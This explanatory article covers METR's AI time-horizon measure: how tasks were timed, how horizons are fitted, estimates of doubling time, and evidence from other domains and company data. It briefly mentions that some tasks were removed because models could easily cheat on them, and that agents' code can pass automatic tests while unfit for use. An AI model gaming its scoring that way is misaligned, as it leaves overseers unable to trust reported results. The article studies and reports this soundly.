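# METR's AI time-horizon trend and its use in forecasting transformative AI

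## What is a time horizon, and how did METR find that it doubles?

The time horizon measures how capable AI agents are, in minutes and hours of human work. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps to carry out a task. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success, measured by how long a skilled person with little prior context needs for the same task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and measured a faster pace. Forecasters use the trend to estimate when AI will be able to do the work of software engineers and AI researchers.

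METR built the measure because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, noted that the models of early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably handle low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), attributed the gap to the way people build benchmarks. Many consist of artificial problems. Developers often choose problems because current models fail at them, which skews any comparison with people. Models also reach the top of each scale quickly, so no single benchmark could compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take people gives a much longer scale, which can include both a three-second task and an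 eight-hour one.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Models from before 2023 score zero on both sets, so the team wrote 66 single-step tasks that people finish in one to 30 seconds. The task writers ran no models while drafting these, to avoid biasing the results.

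One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

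People then did the tasks while being timed, making more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. METR's own staff did the very short tasks, and for the longer ones METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. The geometric mean suits times that vary by multiples. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, estimated in a note for METR (January 2026) that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no human timings and used researchers' estimates.

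Leaving out the failed attempts is more debatable. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. If the people who failed were the ones who would have needed longest, the recorded times are too short, which would make the models look weaker than they are. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and think it is worst on the longest tasks. They left the failures out because many had little to do with difficulty, since the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to the next job.

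### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Where a task had a graded score, the pass mark was a human standard; on RE-Bench it was the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours. For each AI model the team then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of a task's human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in a form equivalent to this:

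logit p(t) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of human time t, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a sets where on the scale the fall occurs. The logarithm of even odds is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. For any other success rate p, the horizon is 2^((a − logit p)/b). METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the same rule as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is b divided by ln 2.

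If an agent has a 60-minute horizon and b = 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers its log odds of success by 0.6, which divides the odds by about 1.8. The agent therefore succeeds about 65% of the time on half-hour tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 35% on two-hour tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log odds of 1.39. Reaching it from 50% takes 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings of task length, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. A smaller b would make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter for the same 50% horizon.

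The method adapts item response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests, which estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the answers alone. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, which is why the horizon is expressed in units of time. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption held up well on the 2025 suite, where the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take over about four hours.

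### The seven-month line

Finally, METR plotted each model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale against its public release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time. The March 2025 analysis covered eleven frontier models, from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, with 59 minutes. The increase amounts to almost eleven doublings in six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. A revised version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, whose horizon was about 110 minutes, and the estimate moved to 207 days (166 to 240).

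Kwa and colleagues estimated the confidence interval for the doubling time by bootstrapping. They redrew the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and refitted everything each time. The error bars on any single model are wide, but the errors are largely shared. A draw of easy tasks, for example, lengthens every model's horizon, which raises the trend line without much changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon. An exponential curve fitted the data far better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

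The data already showed signs that the pace had picked up. In the revised paper, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and o3's time horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). METR put little weight on the 2024 trend because it was based on only six or seven frontier models. METR suspected that developers had begun training models specifically to act as agents, but could not tell whether the gains from this would continue or were a one-time improvement.

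### Why 50% and 80%, but not 99%

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. METR chose it because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly, and also reports an 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. Across all the models, the 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate as the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon is less of an independent check on the 50% horizon than it seems, because METR calculates both from one fitted curve with two parameters. Kwa explains in METR's January 2026 note that a model that improves at very hard tasks can get a flatter curve, and therefore a shorter 80% horizon, without getting worse at any task.

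METR has too few tasks to measure time horizons at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that this would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, and the whole 2025 suite had 170. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the ones it can measure, but estimates of their current length depend on which curve is fitted to the data.

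The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon at success rate p would be ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. With a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length roughly four years after the 50% horizon did.

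Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He proposed that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He also noticed that the human attempts did not follow this pattern. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded on more than 20% of them.

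AI agents turned out not to follow Ord's constant failure rate either. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6. The table applies the three curves to an agent whose 50% horizon is 60 minutes.

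| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve, b = 0.6 | 12 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Ord's constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |

At an 80% success rate, the horizons given by the Weibull and logistic curves differ by a factor of two. At 99% they differ by a factor of about 17, so a 99% horizon for a current model depends mostly on which curve is used. The data cannot settle which curve is better, since Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

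### Common misreadings

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that enthusiasts cite METR's chart as proof that human-level AI is close, while others cite it as a sign of approaching catastrophe. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. Most of the confusion about what it does measure comes from its unit.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. METR thinks of a long task as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers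 the earlier ones.

The horizon also covers only self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by large factors. Even within software, task lengths are based on how long the work would take someone like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and a person who knows the project well would often finish sooner. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day. Nor is every task shorter than eight hours worth handing to it, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

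A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of success, all six runs on a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models and 228 tasks. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right odds. Running an agent again after a failure therefore helps much less than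 it would if every run had a 50% chance of success, because many of its failures are on tasks it cannot do at all.

Ord's half-life model assumes that every task carries the same risk of failure per minute. If that were true, runs on a task near the horizon would split about evenly between success and failure, but mostly they don't. Tasks of equal length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty for a given model. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would look in aggregate like a failure rate that falls over time. A k below 1 may therefore reflect the variety of METR's tasks, and doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

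## How fast is the horizon growing now, and how firm is the number?

The time horizon now doubles about twice as fast as METR first reported. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. The doubling time is the firmer figure.

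### From seven months to under four

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite, TH1.0, with a larger one, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated horizons for 14 models. The table shows the doubling times on both suites, with confidence intervals where METR gave them, and the annual growth each doubling time implies.

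| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1.0 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× |
| Since 2019 | TH1.1 | 196 days | – | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days | – | 10× |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17× |

The doubling time since 2019 could change little because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because the new tasks lowered the start of the trend line and raised its end. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Both estimates used mostly the same models, so the drop came mainly from the change of tasks and is not evidence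 of faster progress. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Comparing periods within one suite gives better evidence of a real speed-up. If horizons had grown at a constant rate, every starting year would give about the same doubling time. On TH1.1, the doubling time gets shorter with each later start, and the interval for the years since 2023 excludes 196 days. On TH1.0, the interval for the years since 2023 was wide enough to include 196 days.

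Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration in several other measures around when companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautioned that the speed-up may be weaker on tasks whose answers are harder to check, because developers can less easily train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right.

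The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within TH1.1's interval for the years since 2023 but longer than the 89 days since 2024. The update therefore supports the faster pace but doesn't show a further speed-up. It implies roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about TH1.1, had given the same rate, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

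### Measuring near the top of the scale

To estimate precisely the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough long tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to failing too few. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that such a measurement is very noisy, as Understanding AI reported. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

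Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the scale. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow, and the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested how other changes to the analysis would affect Opus 4.6's estimated horizon.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
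|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result seems paradoxical because turning failures into successes lowers the horizon. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. With few long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

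About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because the model did so well on the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change a result. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

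The human times are another weak point. METR successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It calculated that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. To correct for this, METR added noise to the human times, tracked how the horizon changed as the noise increased, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

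Every figure in the table is inside the published interval, though the lowest is only just inside. Most of the changes METR tried lowered the horizon, so the true value is more likely to be below 12 hours than above it, at least for tasks like those in the suite.

The tasks in TH2, the suite METR introduced in November 2026, should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks produce the failures METR needs to measure a strong model's horizon, but timing people on them is harder. A single attempt at a 40-hour task takes a person a working week, and METR had already estimated, rather than measured, the times for 26 of TH1.1's 31 long tasks. The 27-hour reading therefore probably depends on estimated times at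 least as much as Opus 4.6's 12-hour reading did.

Cotra, who works at METR, questions whether much longer horizons would mean anything. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide, so it may be a bundle of shorter tasks. If all large projects were bundles of this kind, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that they are, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days or weeks a large team would need.

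In March 2026, Cotra guessed that horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's January median forecast of 24 hours, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

### Why the doubling time is firmer than the horizons

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time. This reanalysis, posted on LessWrong on 29 November, widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.6's anywhere from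 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The reason is that METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂(h) = c + d/D

The trend line is log₂(h) = d/D + c, where h is the horizon, d is a model's release date, D is the doubling time and c sets the height of the line. If every estimate of how long a task takes people is too short by a factor of two, correcting the error doubles every horizon. This adds 1 to every value of log₂(h), which raises the line but leaves its slope, 1/D, unchanged.

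An error that grows with task length changes the slope. METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with the times for easy ones. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but only half the true length for 16-hour tasks, with the gap widening steadily in between. The range from one minute to 16 hours, which METR measures as about ten doublings, would really be about eleven, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the measured one. If the same twofold error built up entirely between two hours and 16 hours, three measured doublings would really be four, and the doubling time over that stretch would be 25% shorter. This error could therefore distort trends fitted only to recent models more than the trend since 2019. ErnestScribbler could not test for it and has asked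 METR for the data.

By contrast, if the noise METR described means that the longest tasks are shorter than recorded, recent models' horizons have grown less than they seem to have. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1. Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, has a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 4.6 months. Reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time to about five months. For the doubling time to return to seven months, Opus 4.6's horizon would have to be under two hours, well below the bottom of its confidence interval.

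### Does every doubling mean the same improvement?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this by letting the relationship bend:

logit pⱼ(t) = αⱼ − β·f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of AI j, and β is a slope that all the AIs share. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can bend or flatten but never fall. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes METR's curve with a shared slope. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each model. Sharing one curve lets the results of all 26 AIs inform its shape.

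Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller model based on item response theory. Each task's difficulty combines the value of f for its human time, an adjustment shared with similar tasks and an adjustment specific to that task. The model also accounts for how repeated runs on a task tend to have the same result.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. In that flat range, how long a task takes a human poorly predicts whether an AI will complete it. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold and look equally large on METR's chart. At any task length, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only a little more likely to succeed than one with a four-minute horizon.

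To check their models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. On average, both models were more accurate than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, the new curves nearly coincide with the old one. The flat stretch therefore changes the interpretation of progress in the GPT-4 era much more than it changes estimates of current horizons.

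Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Neither they nor METR use release dates when estimating horizons, so the straight line on the chart is not built into the method. They also found that the AIs' abilities, αⱼ, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability on the suite more closely than the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. If so, the speed-up probably does not come from the flat stretch, but readers should take the minutes and hours less literally.

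Difficulty may level off again among tasks longer than those in TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans beyond about a day. If it levelled off, a small gain in ability would produce a huge jump in the horizon, but if it rose more steeply, real progress would barely raise the horizon.

### Which growth curves fit the data

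METR's exponential curve fit the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 far better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. In a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date.

The result firmly rules out linear growth, which could not take the horizon from two seconds in 2019 to an hour in early 2025 and 12 hours a year later. It is weaker evidence against accelerating growth, because the comparison ends before most of the models that revealed the speed-up. The doubling time would be shorter for later starting years whether growth switched once to a faster exponential around 2024 or each doubling was steadily shorter than the last. The increase from 89 days in January to about 110 in November is slight evidence for a single switch, though METR changed its tasks in between. In a February 2026 LessWrong analysis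 that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss argued that METR's data cannot be used to distinguish between trajectories.

A logistic curve over time starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. METR calls it a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and notes that small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different ceilings. This is because the curve's relative growth rate is proportional to 1 − h/L, where h is the horizon and L is the ceiling, so growth has slowed by only 10% when the horizon reaches a tenth of the ceiling. That would lengthen a doubling time from 3.6 months to four, a smaller difference than the uncertainty in TH1.1's estimate for the years since 2023.

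The data do not rule out a ceiling of 270 hours, ten times the longest current horizon. If the horizon is now 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, exponential growth would take it to about 270 hours in one year and 2,700 in two. A logistic curve with the same starting point and current growth rate, but a 270-hour ceiling, would reach about 160 hours in one year and 256 in two.

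## Does the trend hold outside tidy software tasks?

Horizons often grow exponentially outside METR's software tasks too, but their lengths differ enormously between domains. An AI could improve as fast at operating a web browser as at programming and still be years behind at it. In many kinds of work, the time a task takes people barely predicts whether AI will succeed at it, so a horizon measured in hours means little there, even if it is growing fast.

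### Growth rates and levels in other domains

The main comparison across domains is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks that had published scores for many AI models and some basis for estimating human times, then fitted its usual curve. Some benchmarks had only a published overall score, which is not enough to determine both the position and the slope of the curve, so METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6, and found the horizon that would produce that score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's.

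| Domain | Examples | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, LiveCodeBench | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driver-assistance software | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Not meaningful | – |

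METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Its suite was in the middle of the group with the longest horizons, so the software trend was not an artifact of METR's tasks. Computer use had a much shorter horizon but a similar growth rate, which put it about two years behind. OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor tools may explain part of the lag. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

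Self-driving improved far more slowly, with a doubling time of 20 months. That is growth of about 50% a year, while a doubling time of four months means an eightfold increase each year. METR used a different method for self-driving because the average time between failures is already a kind of horizon.

The individual estimates are rough. For OSWorld, METR took human times from the length of recorded demonstrations. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa estimated how long contestants should spend on each question from his own experience of the contest. The choice of domains is a more serious problem. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy for developers to train models on similar problems, and people may build them mostly in areas where they expect progress soon. METR noted that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States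 are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Because the sample includes so few domains where progress is slow, the study provides little evidence on whether lagging skills catch up.

The recent acceleration may apply to fewer kinds of tasks than the overall growth does. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that has not been a focus of recent training, did not show the same acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change.

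### Where human time predicts little

In its cross-domain study, METR also tested the measure's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI by checking how steeply success fell with task length. It set aside benchmarks on which most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video length only weakly predicts whether models answer questions about a video correctly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed to answer each one. Doubling the length of the relevant segments lowered the success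 rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps, because the questions about them are usually no longer or more involved. Video length is also a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer, so these results don't show that human time would be a poor predictor of success.

Job price also did poorly as a substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, it did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete a job. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time appeared to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a benchmark can lose its usefulness for measuring horizons as models improve.

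The strongest evidence against human time as a general yardstick comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary work. The team took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They had 41 AI models write responses to about 12,000 examples of these tasks. People with experience of the work then estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the response without edits.

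By that standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time. With human time t in minutes, the fitted curve was

logit p(t) = 1.02 − 0.27·log₁₀(t)

Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. On METR's software tasks, where the slope is 0.6 per doubling, the same increase would reduce it to 17%. In roughly half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Even the steepest slope, 0.39 per tenfold increase, is only 0.12 per doubling, less than half of METR's cutoff for a meaningful horizon.

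A horizon is hard to interpret when the slope is this flat. The curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, but lowering it by five percentage points near the crossing would move the horizon to about 18 hours. The curve also pools small and large models released from 2023 to 2025.

Similar doubling times can also describe very different rates of improvement. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6. But in their data, success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a doubling requires a gain of only about two percentage points in the success rate. On METR's suite, it requires a gain of about 15 points, starting from 50%. Over a year, the odds of success on a task of fixed length would rise by a factor of about 1.4 on the work tasks and about seven on METR's.

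Mertens and colleagues interpret the flat slope as a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually on tasks of every length, rather than a wave that suddenly makes tasks of a certain length possible. Newer models' success rates were higher by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which supports this interpretation. If progress continues at the same pace, the researchers expect success rates of 88–97% by 2030, but they consider this a fast scenario because growth could slow.

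The slope may be flat because many long office tasks involve more material but not a longer chain of dependent steps. In METR's longer tasks, by contrast, an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Some of the flatness may also come from the method. Workers estimated the human times, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. A reader judging a long document may miss mistakes that an automatic test would catch. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole sevenfold difference in slope.

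### Messy work and judgment

Unlike METR's tasks, real jobs tend to involve other people, unstated requirements and standards that no program can check. METR calls tasks with more of these features messier, and its original paper found that agents did worse on them. In follow-up research, success rates also fell substantially when METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, according to its page of current horizons. Code can pass an automatic test and still be unfit for use, because the test covers only what its designer thought to check.

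In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks related to AI research. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks test judgment that matters in research, such as recognizing which ideas are worth pursuing. But two examples are weak evidence for a general claim about judgment, and neither result shows how fast models are improving. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, though they did worse on these than on checkable ones.

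The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Choosing a research direction provides little feedback for reinforcement learning, because the result may take months to appear and even then may not show whether the choice was good.

Epoch AI found a similar gap on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organization. None of them, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is one organization's standard, and a model that falls short of it can still save staff a great deal of time.

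### How often agents finish real research tasks

AI companies can observe whether agents finish the work that staff give them, which benchmarks only approximate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents perform inside the company. The table shows the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

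| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. They also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. For these tasks, the type of work may predict success better than task length does.

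That variation complicates the trend, because the mix of tasks can change. The Rundown AI noted in its account of OpenAI's previous report, from September, that agents were doing more troubleshooting and monitoring. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from writing such code to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by about 11 percentage points even if the agents didn't improve. The opposite shift is just as plausible. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

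The September report also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success charts. If agents failed at most of those tasks, the published rates were too high. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a long task may still be very useful, but it has not completed the task in METR's sense.

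### Are extrapolated horizons 33 times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data contradict the horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the horizons in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, he calculates ratios of 111 and 114.

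Each ratio divides the horizon implied by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by a horizon estimated from company data. ECI combines many benchmarks into one number but has no unit of time, so Naam converts the score into the horizon the model would be expected to have on METR's chart. The company data come from OpenAI's November report and the documentation Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

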